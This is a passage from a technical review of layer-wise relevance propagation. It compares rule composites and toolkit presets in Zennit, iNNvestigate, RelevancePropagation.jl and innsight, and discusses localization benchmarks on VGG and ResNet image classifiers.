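So the upper convolutions used epsilon, and seven of the thirteen convolutions did not use gamma. The ε here is also far larger than needed to prevent division by zero. Leaving biases aside, a neuron whose $z$ equals the layer's root mean square passes on 80% of its relevance, and a neuron at a tenth of that value passes on 29%. The backward pass treats max-pooling layers as average pooling and applies the rule of their zone. In the tutorial's other example, a digit classifier made only of dense layers, Montavon also uses epsilon and gamma at different depths, so the chapter's zones depend on a layer's position in the network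 rather than its type.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a different composite, which uses the z or epsilon rule in the dense layers, alpha-beta in all the convolutions, and often the flat or box rule at the input. The two composites differ most in the upper convolutions, where alpha-beta separates positive from negative contributions and the other composite keeps them together. Toolkit presets draw on both.

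The evidence for the recipe was almost entirely visual until October 2019, when Kohlbrenner and colleagues published the first quantitative comparison. They write that earlier work with layer-dependent rules, including the age-and-gender and Clever Hans studies, had justified the benefits "only based on human observation". They tested alpha-beta composites with and without the flat rule but did not test the gamma rule, so the chapter's zones still rested on theory and on how the heatmaps looked.

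## The presets in iNNvestigate, Zennit and other toolkits

Most toolkit presets choose a rule by a layer's type and ignore its depth. This makes them easy to apply to a new network, but the same preset can produce very different kinds of explanation on different networks. Toolkits also differ in the size of epsilon, the treatment of biases and other details that a preset's name doesn't specify, so two people who report the same preset may have computed different heatmaps.

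### What each preset applies

iNNvestigate is a Python library for models built in Keras, and Zennit is one for models built in PyTorch. iNNvestigate has two "sequential" presets, A and B, each with a flat variant. Mayor-Torres, Medina-DeVilliers and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition*, tried both on a classifier of brain recordings. Both presets apply the epsilon rule to dense layers and the alpha-beta rule to convolutions, with α = 1 and β = 0 in preset A and α = 2 and β = 1 in preset B. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* lists four presets with the same assignments and adds EpsilonGammaBox and ExcitationBackprop.

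| Zennit preset | iNNvestigate preset | First convolution | Other convolutions | Dense layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | A | z-plus | z-plus | epsilon |
| EpsilonPlusFlat | A, flat | flat | z-plus | epsilon |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | B | alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | epsilon |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | B, flat | flat | alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | epsilon |
| EpsilonGammaBox | none | box | gamma, γ = 0.25 | epsilon |
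| ExcitationBackprop | none | z-plus | z-plus | z-plus |

Zennit sets ε to 10⁻⁶ by default and adds a stabilizer of the same size to the denominators of its other rules. EpsilonGammaBox has no default pixel range, so the user must supply the lowest and highest values. *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2018) introduces the iNNvestigate library but doesn't define the sequential presets or give a default ε, so a paper that uses preset A or B should state its ε.

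ExcitationBackprop is equivalent to applying the z-plus rule uniformly, which makes it a useful baseline. In a ReLU network, it differs from EpsilonPlus only in the dense layers, so comparing the two shows the effect of using the epsilon rule there.

Zennit's presets treat layers without weights as follows:

| Layer | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Average pooling | Norm rule |
| Sum of two branches | Norm rule |
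| Max-pooling | no rule, so the ordinary gradient applies |
| Activation, such as ReLU | Pass rule (ExcitationBackprop uses the ordinary gradient) |
| Batch normalization | no rule, unless the user merges it or adds one |

The Norm rule divides relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each adds to the output. If an average-pooling block contains activations of 3 and 1, they receive 75% and 25% of the relevance. The Pass rule passes relevance back unchanged. Max-pooling needs no rule because its gradient goes entirely to the largest input. Padding, cropping and concatenation need none either, because their gradients carry relevance back to where each value came from.

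### How a layer gets its rule

Zennit changes how PyTorch computes gradients. Normally, PyTorch multiplies by each layer's derivative as it goes backward through the network. Zennit replaces this step with a propagation rule in each layer that has one, so the "gradient" that PyTorch returns at the pixels is the relevance. A layer without a rule keeps its ordinary derivative and raises no error, so a missing rule is easy to overlook.

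A preset is an ordered list of layer types, each with a rule. For every layer, Zennit goes down the list and uses the rule for the first type that matches. The order matters because some types include others. For example, Zennit has a broad type that covers both dense layers and convolutions. If a user lists it with the epsilon rule above "convolution" with z-plus, every convolution gets epsilon. When a user adds entries to a preset, Zennit puts them at the top so that they override the built-in ones. Presets with a special input rule have a second list, which Zennit applies only once, to the first layer that matches it.

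For VGG-16, EpsilonGammaBox works like this:

1. The user supplies the pixel bounds. If this version of the network has batch normalization, the user also supplies a canonizer, which merges those layers before Zennit assigns any rules.
2. The first convolution matches the special list and gets the box rule. Zennit doesn't use that list again.
3. The ReLU after it matches "activation" and gets the Pass rule, as does every later ReLU.
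4. The second convolution is not an activation, a sum or an average-pooling layer, so it matches the "convolution" entry and gets the gamma rule with γ = 0.25. The other eleven convolutions get the same.
5. The five max-pooling layers match nothing and keep their ordinary gradient.
6. The version of VGG in torchvision, PyTorch's collection of image models, has an average-pooling layer before the dense layers. It gets the Norm rule. For a 224 × 224 image the grid is already 7 × 7 at that point, so there is nothing to average and relevance passes through unchanged.
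7. The three dense layers get the epsilon rule with ε = 10⁻⁶.
8. The user sets the relevance of the chosen class to 1 and of every other class to 0, then asks PyTorch for the gradient at the pixels.

Starting from 1 instead of the logit changes only the scale of the heatmap. With no losses, the pixel relevances then sum to 1.

The composite from the 2019 overview chapter differs from this result in that it uses epsilon instead of gamma in the upper six convolutions and treats max-pooling differently.

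Zennit's tutorial *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* shows the steps in code on VGG-11, a smaller VGG network. The tutorial loads random weights by default, so its heatmaps illustrate the code but can't be used to judge the quality of the presets.

### The same preset on other networks

VGG-16 has three dense layers and thirteen convolutions, but many newer networks are built differently. The number of layers that receive each rule under EpsilonGammaBox varies accordingly:

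| Network | Box | Gamma | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 52 | 1 |
| Typical vision transformer | 1 | 0 | all dense layers |
| Network of dense layers only | 0 | 0 | all |

A ResNet has only one dense layer, so EpsilonPlus is very close to uniform z-plus. In ResNet-50, the backward pass applies the epsilon rule to that layer and then z-plus to fifty-three convolutions, which is why mixing rules did not stop the convergence that Sixt and colleagues observed.

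A ResNet also has shortcuts that add each block's input to the output of its convolutions. PyTorch does not represent this addition as a layer, so Zennit cannot attach a rule to it. The ordinary gradient then passes the full relevance down both paths, and if the layers in the block conserve relevance, the total doubles at every block. Rescaling the heatmap removes that factor, but both paths still receive equal relevance even if one contributed little. Zennit's ResNet canonizer replaces the addition with an explicit sum layer, so that the Norm rule can split relevance between the paths in proportion to their contributions. The tutorial shows both options.

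The explicit sum creates a problem for the gamma rule. In *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a GitHub discussion between Zennit's users and developers, a user reported ResNet-50 heatmaps in which a few spots held nearly all the relevance. One contributor explained that the gamma rule assumes positive outputs. This assumption does no harm in VGG-16, because a ReLU sets negative outputs to zero and they receive no relevance. In a ResNet, the last convolution of a block feeds the sum without a ReLU in between, so a neuron with a negative output can receive relevance.

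Suppose such a neuron has contributions of +4 and −5, so its output is −1. With γ = 0.25, the positive contribution becomes 5 and the denominator becomes 5 − 5 = 0, leaving only the stabilizer of 10⁻⁶. Each input's share is then about five million times the relevance the neuron received, with opposite signs. With γ = 4, the denominator is 20 − 5 = 15 and the shares are moderate. This fits the developers' test on ResNet-18 with biases off, where relevance was far from conserved with the default γ and γ = 4 did better. The contributor also tried a gamma rule that strengthens negative contributions when the output is negative, and found that the total relevance stayed bounded and the heatmaps looked sensible. The experiment was small and judged partly by eye, but the arithmetic supports the result, since this rule can only move the denominator away from zero.

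The user's own composite assigned rules by position, using the VGG-16 boundaries from Montavon's tutorial, which apply the z rule from module 31 onward. Those modules are the dense head in VGG-16, but ResNet-50 has more than a hundred modules, so most of its convolutions got the z rule. Matching by position therefore transfers no better than matching by type unless the user adjusts the boundaries.

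A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them mostly with dense layers. In common implementations, the only convolution is the one that embeds the patches, so EpsilonGammaBox never uses the gamma rule and EpsilonPlus uses z-plus in only one layer. EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat become the same method, because they differ only in the convolutions after the first. Since the patches don't overlap, both give every pixel in a patch the same relevance. ExcitationBackprop is nearly the same as EpsilonPlus on a ResNet but very different on a vision transformer, because it applies z-plus to all the dense layers.

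These presets also have no rule for layer normalization or for the products inside attention, so the ordinary gradient applies there. A study that reports using "EpsilonPlus" on a transformer has in effect combined the epsilon rule with plain gradients.

People often use networks made only of dense layers for tables of measurements. On these networks, EpsilonPlus applies the epsilon rule to every layer. EpsilonPlusFlat is worse because Zennit applies its flat rule to the first layer even if that layer is dense, which gives every measurement the same score. According to Zennit's class reference, the box rule in EpsilonGammaBox applies only to the first convolution, but the guide describes it as applying to a first dense layer too.

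The effect of a flat preset also depends on the size of the first-layer filters. In VGG-16, each first-layer neuron covers a 3 × 3 patch in three colours, so the flat rule spreads its relevance over 27 values. Mayor-Torres and colleagues used the flat variant of preset B on recordings with 30 electrode channels and 752 time points. Their first-layer filters cover 100 time points and 10 channels, so the rule spreads each neuron's relevance over 1,000 values. At 500 measurements a second, this blurs the heatmap over about 200 milliseconds. They compared the heatmaps in 500-millisecond windows, so some blurring is tolerable, but narrower peaks in such a heatmap would be hard to trust.

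### The size of epsilon

Presets with "epsilon" in their names can behave like the z rule or quite differently from it, depending on the value. Leaving biases aside, a neuron with pre-activation $z$ passes on the fraction $|z|/(|z| + \varepsilon)$ of its relevance:

| Pre-activation | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 50% | 4% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 91% | 29% |
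| 1 | almost 100% | 99% | 80% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 98% |

With Zennit's default, the epsilon rule is the z rule for almost every neuron, whereas a value of 0.25 filters out weakly driven ones.

The effect of a fixed ε also depends on the scale of a layer's activations. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the pre-activations in the rescaled layer are ten times larger, so ε = 0.25 absorbs less relevance there. Montavon's tutorial avoids this by scaling its 0.25 to each layer. If a paper reports only "ε = 0.25", the value may be either fixed or scaled.

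Zennit supports both, and its VGG tutorial includes an example with ε = 0.1 scaled to the layer. Instead of adding ε to the denominator, users can also apply a floor, which raises small denominators to ε and leaves larger ones unchanged. With ε = 0.25, a neuron with a denominator of 1 keeps all its relevance instead of 80%, and one with a denominator of 0.1 keeps 40% instead of 29%.

### Biases

Toolkits handle biases differently in the alpha-beta rule. Koenen and Wright (2023) found this in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* when they compared relevances from their R package, innsight, with those from the Python toolkits on 1,600 small untrained networks they had generated. For the z, epsilon and alpha-beta rules, innsight matched Zennit and Captum to within rounding error after they adjusted for Captum's treatment of average pooling. It also mostly matched iNNvestigate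 for the z and epsilon rules, but the alpha-beta results clearly differed whenever the network had biases.

They traced the difference with a network of one neuron. It has one input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, so its output is 0.75. In innsight, a negative bias belongs with the negative contributions. The positive part contains only the input, which receives

$$R = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{1} \cdot 0.75 = 0.75\,\alpha.$$

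That gives 0.75 for α = 1 and 1.5 for α = 2. iNNvestigate (version 2.0.2) returned 1 and 2. Koenen and Wright think it probably adds the bias to the positive part despite its sign, which would give

$$R = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{1 - 0.25} \cdot 0.75 = \alpha.$$

This matches the values it returned. If the explanation is right, the effect can be much larger for neurons with small activations. A neuron with positive contributions of 1 and a bias of −0.9 has an activation of 0.1. Under α = 1, it would pass on ten times the relevance it received, whereas under innsight's version it would pass on the same amount. Rescaling the heatmap does not remove the effect, because the factor varies between neurons.

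Preset A and EpsilonPlus therefore nominally use the same rules but can produce different heatmaps on a network with biases, such as VGG-16. The same is true of preset B and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1. The comparison used untrained networks and one version of iNNvestigate, so it does not show how much the difference matters on a trained classifier or whether other versions behave the same way.

Zennit's presets keep biases by default, but users can set them to zero for the relevance computation. Setting them to zero improves conservation but removes a term that sometimes kept the denominator away from zero. In the GitHub discussion, a developer noted that VGG needs a larger ε when the bias is left out.

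### Box bounds and batch normalization

The box rule needs the range of values that the network receives, and most image classifiers receive normalized pixels. The usual ImageNet preprocessing scales each colour to between 0 and 1, then subtracts the average for that colour and divides by its standard deviation. For red, the average is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so black becomes −2.12 and white becomes 2.25. Green ranges from −2.04 to 2.43 and blue from −1.80 to 2.64. Zennit's tutorial computes the bounds by passing a black image and a white image through the same normalization, which is the safest method.

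Two easy mistakes with the bounds change the result. The first is to use 0 and 1 for normalized pixels. A black pixel then falls below the lower bound, and the rule assigns it a negative quantity, which should never happen. The second is to set the bounds too wide. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021), the paper that presents Zennit, uses −3 and 3 in its code example, which feeds the network random numbers. On a photograph, these bounds would give the red value of a black pixel about a sixth as much relevance as that of a white pixel with the same positive weight, when it should receive none. A Zennit developer also reported in the GitHub discussion that a lower bound far below the data makes the heatmap unstable.

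Under the same preset name, a user can merge batch normalization into the neighbouring layer with a canonizer, have Zennit ignore it with the Pass rule, or leave it unchanged. If the user leaves it unchanged, its ordinary derivative multiplies the relevance by the layer's scale factor.

Suppose a neuron in a z-plus convolution has contributions of +3 and −1 and no bias, so its output is 2. Batch normalization then halves this and adds 2, which gives 3, and the neuron receives a relevance of 3.

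- **Merged:** the positive contribution becomes 1.5 and the shift becomes a bias of 2. The input with the positive contribution gets 3 × 1.5/3.5, or about 1.29, and the bias absorbs the rest.
- **Ignored:** the input gets all 3.
- **Left alone:** the scale factor halves the relevance to 1.5, and the input gets 1.5.

If the user merges the layers and also sets biases to zero, the input again gets 3, as it does when the user ignores batch normalization. The two results match whenever the scale is positive, because a positive scale cancels out of the shares. If the scale is negative, an input that raised the convolution's output lowers the final value, and only merging accounts for this. A paper that applies a preset to a network with batch normalization should therefore state which treatment it uses.

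### Other toolkits

RelevancePropagation.jl, a toolkit for the Julia language, has five presets with the same names as Zennit's and the same default ε and γ. RelevancePropagation.jl's *API Reference* prints their full lists of rules, which makes several differences visible:

| | Zennit | RelevancePropagation.jl |
|---|---|---|
| When two entries match a layer | the first one wins | the later one wins |
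| Flat preset on a dense first layer | flat rule | epsilon rule |
| Unmerged batch normalization | ordinary derivative | ignored |
| Layer normalization | ordinary derivative | its own rule |

A custom composite translated between the Julia toolkit and Zennit needs its entries reordered, because general entries come before special cases in the Julia toolkit, while Zennit needs the special cases first. On tabular data, EpsilonPlusFlat gives a usable explanation in Julia and a meaningless one in Zennit. The Julia toolkit also includes a generalized gamma rule that handles negative outputs, similar to the fix proposed for Zennit, but its EpsilonGammaBox preset uses the plain gamma rule.

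innsight has no named presets. Its default is the z rule throughout, and users can build a composite by giving a rule for each layer type. Its epsilon rule uses ε = 0.01 by default. Users can also choose to treat max-pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, as Montavon's tutorial does.

The default for innsight's alpha-beta rule can mislead users. The package's formula has a plus before β, and the default α = 0.5 makes β = 0.5 as well. In the convention with a minus sign, that is α = 0.5 and β = −0.5, which is neither of the common settings and gives positive relevance to negative contributions. For the neuron in the earlier example, with a relevance of 12 and contributions of +3, +1 and −1, the inputs would receive 4.5, 1.5 and 6, so the input with the negative contribution would get the most. To reproduce preset B in innsight, users have to set α = 2, which makes β = −1. Mayor-Torres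 and colleagues mix the two conventions, printing the formula with a plus but giving β = 1. Taken literally, their formula would triple the relevance of any neuron that has contributions of both signs.

Captum is a general explanation library for PyTorch. Anders and colleagues criticize it for lacking rules specific to each layer type, which makes a modern composite laborious to set up. Anders and colleagues were presenting a competing toolkit, but Koenen and Wright also found gaps in Captum's LRP support. They noted that both Captum and iNNvestigate apply only the z rule to average pooling. When the pooled inputs are ReLU activations, the z rule gives the same shares as Zennit's Norm rule, apart from the stabilizer. LXT's *On-the-fly Modifications* describes another toolkit in which users assign rules to modules through a composite.

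### What the toolkits cite

The presets have less evidence behind them than their names and descriptions suggest. Alber and colleagues list the z, epsilon and alpha-beta rules among iNNvestigate's methods and show heatmaps for several networks side by side. They do not evaluate the sequential presets, so their paper can be cited for the software but not as evidence for preset A or B.

Anders and colleagues call EpsilonGammaBox a "best-practice" set of rules and cite the 2019 overview chapter for it. But the chapter presents a different composite and gives no measurements for it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, whose paper also has "best practice" in its title, measured only alpha-beta composites, so their results are relevant to EpsilonPlus, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 and the flat variants, but not to EpsilonGammaBox.

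RelevancePropagation.jl cites papers for each rule but none for the presets themselves. Its rule descriptions follow the chapter's zones, but its EpsilonGammaBox preset does not. Koenen and Wright cite the chapter and Kohlbrenner et al. for the idea of combining rules, and let the user choose the combination.

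## Localization tests

The first quantitative evidence for composites came from localization tests, which measure how much relevance falls on the object or image that belongs to the chosen class. Composites usually score higher than uniform rules. Their advantage is large when a picture contains several classes or a small object, but shrinks or disappears when one object fills most of the frame.

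### Object boxes in Pascal VOC and ImageNet

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from Pascal VOC 2007. Many of these show several kinds of object, so the team made a separate heatmap for each class in a photograph, about 15,000 in all. They also tested VGG-16, a deeper network, on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which have one labelled class each. They always explained the true class, even when the network predicted something else.

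All four composites used the z rule (or epsilon with a tiny ε) in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutions. They differed in α (1 or 2) and in whether the first layer used the flat rule. The uniform rules were z and alpha-beta with α = 1 or 2. The researchers left out uniform epsilon because it gave the same results as uniform z. For comparison, they added two non-LRP methods: guided backpropagation and, on ImageNet only, pattern attribution, which estimates from data what signal each neuron responds to.

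The scores assume that the networks rely mostly on the object, and the researchers' occlusion check supports this on average. However, they plotted the fall in the logit against the area covered, so at any given area the curves for covered objects and covered surroundings come from different photographs. Where a fifth of the picture is covered, for example, the first curve comes from photographs with small objects and the second from photographs with large ones. The plot therefore doesn't show directly whether the object or its surroundings mattered more within a single photograph.

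The table gives the size-weighted ratio $\mu_w$ and the plain ratio $\mu$, with the name of the Zennit preset that uses the same rules.

| Method | Zennit preset | VOC $\mu_w$ | VOC $\mu$ | ImageNet $\mu_w$ | ImageNet $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat input | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2 | EpsilonAlpha2Beta1 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
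| Composite, α = 1 | EpsilonPlus | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Composite, α = 1, flat input | EpsilonPlusFlat | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Uniform alpha-beta, α = 2 | none | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| Uniform alpha-beta, α = 1 | ExcitationBackprop | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Uniform z | none | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | GuidedBackprop | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
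| Pattern attribution | none | not tested | not tested | 1.591 | 0.698 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | none | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

An object that covers 5% of the image can reach a $\mu_w$ of 20, while one that covers 80% can reach only 1.25. The average $\mu_w$ therefore depends mostly on small objects.

By that measure, the composites scored highest on both datasets. Uniform alpha-beta with α = 1 differs from the matching composite only in the dense layers. Switching those layers to the z rule raised $\mu_w$ from 1.486 to 2.664 on VOC, but only from 1.609 to 1.704 on ImageNet. Starting from the uniform z rule and changing only the convolutions raised it from 2.128 to 2.664 on VOC and from 1.347 to 1.704 on ImageNet. The rule in the dense layers therefore mattered more than the rule in the convolutions on VOC, where a heatmap often has to separate several classes. The convolution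 rule mattered more on ImageNet, where the network was deeper and noise is worse. The theory behind composites predicts this pattern, but the two tests used different networks as well as different images, so the table cannot separate their effects.

### Where uniform rules keep up

On ImageNet, the plain ratio gives a different ranking. Uniform alpha-beta with α = 2 scored 0.706, higher than every composite except the one with α = 2 and the flat rule, which scored 0.714. Uniform z-plus, at 0.699, also beat the other three composites. Guided backpropagation came second overall with 0.710, although Sixt and colleagues found that it ignores the later layers of the network. A method can evidently score well on this measure without explaining why the network chose one class over another.

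The size of the object accounts for the difference between the two rankings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also averaged $\mu$ over the ImageNet photographs whose box covers at most a quarter, or at most half, of the image:

| Method | Box up to 25% | Box up to 50% | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat input | 0.397 | 0.534 | 0.714 |
| Composite, α = 2 | 0.368 | 0.505 | 0.693 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.347 | 0.489 | 0.690 |
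| Uniform alpha-beta, α = 2 | 0.332 | 0.496 | 0.706 |
| Uniform alpha-beta, α = 1 | 0.306 | 0.475 | 0.699 |
| Uniform z | 0.236 | 0.389 | 0.632 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 0.128 | 0.260 | 0.547 |

For both α = 1 and α = 2, the composite scores higher than its uniform counterpart when the box covers up to half the image, but lower across all images, so it must do worse on larger objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues write that all methods approach a perfect score once the box covers more than half the image, but they don't discuss the reversal.

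One possible reason is that the ratio counts only positive relevance. A composite can mark part of a large dog as evidence against "dog", and that part then drops out of the score. If a heatmap has 80 units of positive relevance on the object and 20 outside it, the ratio is 0.80. If half of the object's relevance turns negative and the relevance outside stays the same, the ratio falls to 40/60, or 0.67, although the heatmap may now be more accurate.

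The table has no error bars, but chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. Since $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of a difference between two averages over 50,000 images is at most about 0.0045. The gap between 0.706 and 0.693 is nearly three times that. Having only one network per photo collection is a larger source of uncertainty.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that using a composite matters more than tuning its parameters, which holds on VOC but not on ImageNet. On VOC, the weakest composite is 0.347 ahead of the best uniform rule in $\mu_w$, while the composites differ among themselves by at most 0.241. On ImageNet, the composites differ by up to 0.198, but the weakest is only about 0.002 ahead of uniform alpha-beta with α = 2. For VGG-16, the choice between EpsilonPlus and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat mattered far more on this test than the choice between EpsilonPlus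 and a well-chosen uniform rule.

The flat rule did not always improve localization either. With α = 2, it raised $\mu_w$ from 2.475 to 2.716 on VOC and from 1.797 to 1.902 on ImageNet. With α = 1, it lowered the score from 2.664 to 2.598 on VOC and made no difference on ImageNet. A likely explanation is that the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 gives neighbouring pixels relevance of opposite signs, and the positive part of this noise lowers the score when it falls in the background. The flat rule adds no new mixture of signs at the input and lets neighbouring values cancel. With α = 1, the first layer creates no such mixture, so the flat rule has no noise to cancel and can only spread some relevance across the edge of a box.

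Changing α alone had no consistent effect. Without the flat rule, α = 1 was better on VOC and α = 2 was better on ImageNet. The composite with α = 2 and the flat rule had the highest $\mu_w$ on both datasets, but on the plain ratio for VOC it came third, behind both α = 1 composites.

### What the study did not test

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested neither the gamma rule nor the box rule, but later papers have made this unclear. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), which studies the uncertainty of explanations, uses what it calls the best-practice rule "recently published by Kohlbrenner et al." and lists its components as the z, epsilon and gamma rules. This combination matches the composite in the 2019 overview chapter much more closely than anything in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' study.

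CaffeNet and VGG-16 both end in several dense layers, and neither has shortcuts between layers. The results therefore may not hold for a ResNet, where the same presets apply the epsilon rule to only one layer.

The VGG-16 scores may also depend on the software. Kohlbrenner and colleagues computed the heatmaps with iNNvestigate, and Koenen and Wright later found that a version of that toolkit handles negative biases in the alpha-beta rule differently from Zennit. If the version used in 2019 did the same, Zennit's presets would give somewhat different scores.

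### Mosaics of several images

Bounding boxes take a lot of work to draw, and on ImageNet a method can score well by marking whatever object is in the image. Mosaics avoid both problems. In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) placed four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, two from the class to be explained and two from other classes. Their score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the two photographs from the explained class, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on the class should score about 0.5.

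The researchers checked the score by replacing trained weights with random ones. For Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, the average score on a cat-and-dog classifier was 0.94 with the trained network and 0.49 with a fully random one. Randomizing only the top layer lowered it to about 0.5. A method therefore cannot score well just by highlighting edges or the centre of the picture, which is an advantage over bounding-box tests. Scores were higher when the two correct photographs were next to each other, so the researchers placed the photographs at random.

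Their version of LRP used epsilon in the dense layers, z-plus in the convolutions and the box rule at the input. This is EpsilonPlus with a different rule in the first layer, and no Zennit preset provides it. They scored it on three networks and four photo collections: cats and dogs, museum artworks sorted by material (MAMe), indoor scenes (MIT67) and ImageNet. Each cell gives the average score for LRP, then for Grad-CAM.

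| Photographs | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.92, 0.91 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| MAMe | 0.72, 0.83 | 0.78, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| MIT67 | 0.69, 0.81 | 0.60, 0.82 | 0.92, 0.92 |
| ImageNet | 0.73, 0.79 | 0.79, 0.84 | 0.88, 0.88 |

Integrated gradients scored between 0.50 and 0.69, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, between 0.50 and 0.58. Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that LRP may be the best method for very accurate networks but becomes less reliable for weaker ones. Accuracy can't fully explain the results, though, because LRP did worst on the VGG-16 trained for indoor scenes, which was right 69% of the time, and better on the ImageNet version of AlexNet, which was right only 36% of the time. Architecture seems to matter at least as much, since LRP scored 0.88 or more on every ResNet-18.

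The comparison included no uniform LRP rule. It shows that one composite localizes well, but not that mixing the rules was the reason.

### The gamma rule in the same test

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, provide the missing test of the gamma rule. Each of their mosaics contains four photographs from different classes, so a heatmap with equal relevance everywhere scores 0.25. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, which makes it less likely that a photograph contains evidence for a neighbour's class. They made 2,000 heatmaps per method from 500 mosaics, for VGG19 and ResNet152, deeper relatives of VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

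Most of their LRP results use the same rules as Arias-Duart and colleagues, with ε = 0.25. This preset localized better than every other method they tried, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and methods that cover parts of the image. They then replaced the z-plus rule in the convolutions with the gamma rule and tried γ = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.25 (z-plus corresponds to infinite γ).

Localization was poor with gamma values up to 0.01, especially in heatmaps of the input pixels. It was good on both networks at 0.1, 0.25 and infinity (the z-plus rule). Rao and colleagues present these results as box plots and print no averages, so the test separates low values from high ones but doesn't reliably rank 0.1, 0.25 and z-plus. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer EpsilonGammaBox to a z-plus composite with the same input rule.

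Rao and colleagues attribute their gamma composite to the 2019 overview chapter, but the version they tested on VGG19, with γ = 0.25, is much closer to Zennit's EpsilonGammaBox preset. The preset's ε, however, defaults to 10⁻⁶. For ResNet152, they merged batch normalization into the neighbouring layers and used Zennit's generalized gamma rule, which handles negative values. EpsilonGammaBox also uses this rule in versions of Zennit that include it, so the good results on ResNet152 are evidence for the preset too. A Zennit contributor traced the unstable heatmaps reported for ResNet-50 to the plain gamma rule.

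### Why the last convolutional layer decides the score

Rao and colleagues explain their results by comparing heatmaps at several depths. When they stopped propagating relevance at the last convolutional layer, gradient times input localized about as well as Grad-CAM. When they continued to the pixels, positive relevance from gradient times input was almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. The network's upper layers therefore separate the photographs, and the z rule loses this separation on the way to the pixels. A rule that uses only positive contributions keeps the sign that relevance had at the last convolutional layer, which preserves the separation.

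Suppose, for example, that the relevance at the last convolutional layer adds up to +6 over the correct photograph and −4 over the other three. Every rule below preserves these sums, but the rules differ in how much positive and negative relevance they create.

| Rule in the convolutions | Correct photograph | Other photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-plus | +6 | −4 | 1.00 |
| gamma | +8 and −2 | +1 and −5 | 0.89 |
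| z | +60 and −54 | +50 and −54 | 0.55 |

The score counts only positive relevance values. It is 6/6 with the z-plus rule and 60/110 with the z rule, although the totals for each photograph are unchanged.

If this account is right, a high score in a mosaic mostly reflects the dense layers, and the convolutions only need to preserve it. Even using the flat rule in every convolution should give a high score, although the heatmap shows little more than a blur where the animal is. Kohlbrenner and colleagues made such heatmaps but did not score them.

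The account also helps explain the high scores on ResNets, which are surprising because Sixt and colleagues found that composites did not prevent convergence on ResNet-50. A mosaic is twice as wide and high as a normal input, so each photograph occupies a 7 × 7 block of the last grid. Relevance can mix thoroughly within a block and still stay mostly in the correct quarter of the mosaic. A heatmap may therefore pass the mosaic test even when its details within each photograph have little to do with the chosen class.

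Another experiment suggests that the uniform z rule preserves information about location, but that noise obscures it. Rao and colleagues blurred the heatmaps for gradient times input, which equals the uniform z rule in a ReLU network. On VGG19, localization kept improving as they widened the blur, up to windows of more than half the mosaic's width. Integrated gradients, blurred with the widest window, beat Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer. Blurring helps because the gradient-times-input values sum to the logit, apart from biases. Their sum over a neighbourhood therefore estimates what that part of the image contributed, and the noise cancels.

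Someone who needs only coarse localization on VGG19 could use the uniform z rule and blur the result. But blurring did not help gradient times input on ResNet18, ResNet152 or a VGG19 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalization is responsible, because it centres the inputs to each layer around zero. The sign of an input is then a poor guide to whether it helped the class, and much of the evidence ends up in the biases, which gradient times input does not attribute to any pixel.

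A large γ also reduces the weight of negative contributions, and z-plus leaves them out. Such a contribution arises when a neuron deep inside the network switches another one off, which may be why the network did not predict a competing class. Rao and colleagues warn that the best-scoring versions of LRP therefore miss part of the network's computation, and they leave a better treatment of negative contributions to future work. Localization scores don't measure this omission because they depend only on where positive relevance ends up.

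### Relevance on pixels that had no influence

In an ordinary mosaic, all four photographs feed the same logit, so relevance on a photograph that doesn't show the target class may still be correct. Rao and colleagues built a stricter test, DiFull, which passes each photograph through the convolutions separately and gives each its own copy of the dense layers. The logit for the top-left photograph then depends only on that photograph, so any relevance on the other three is an error.

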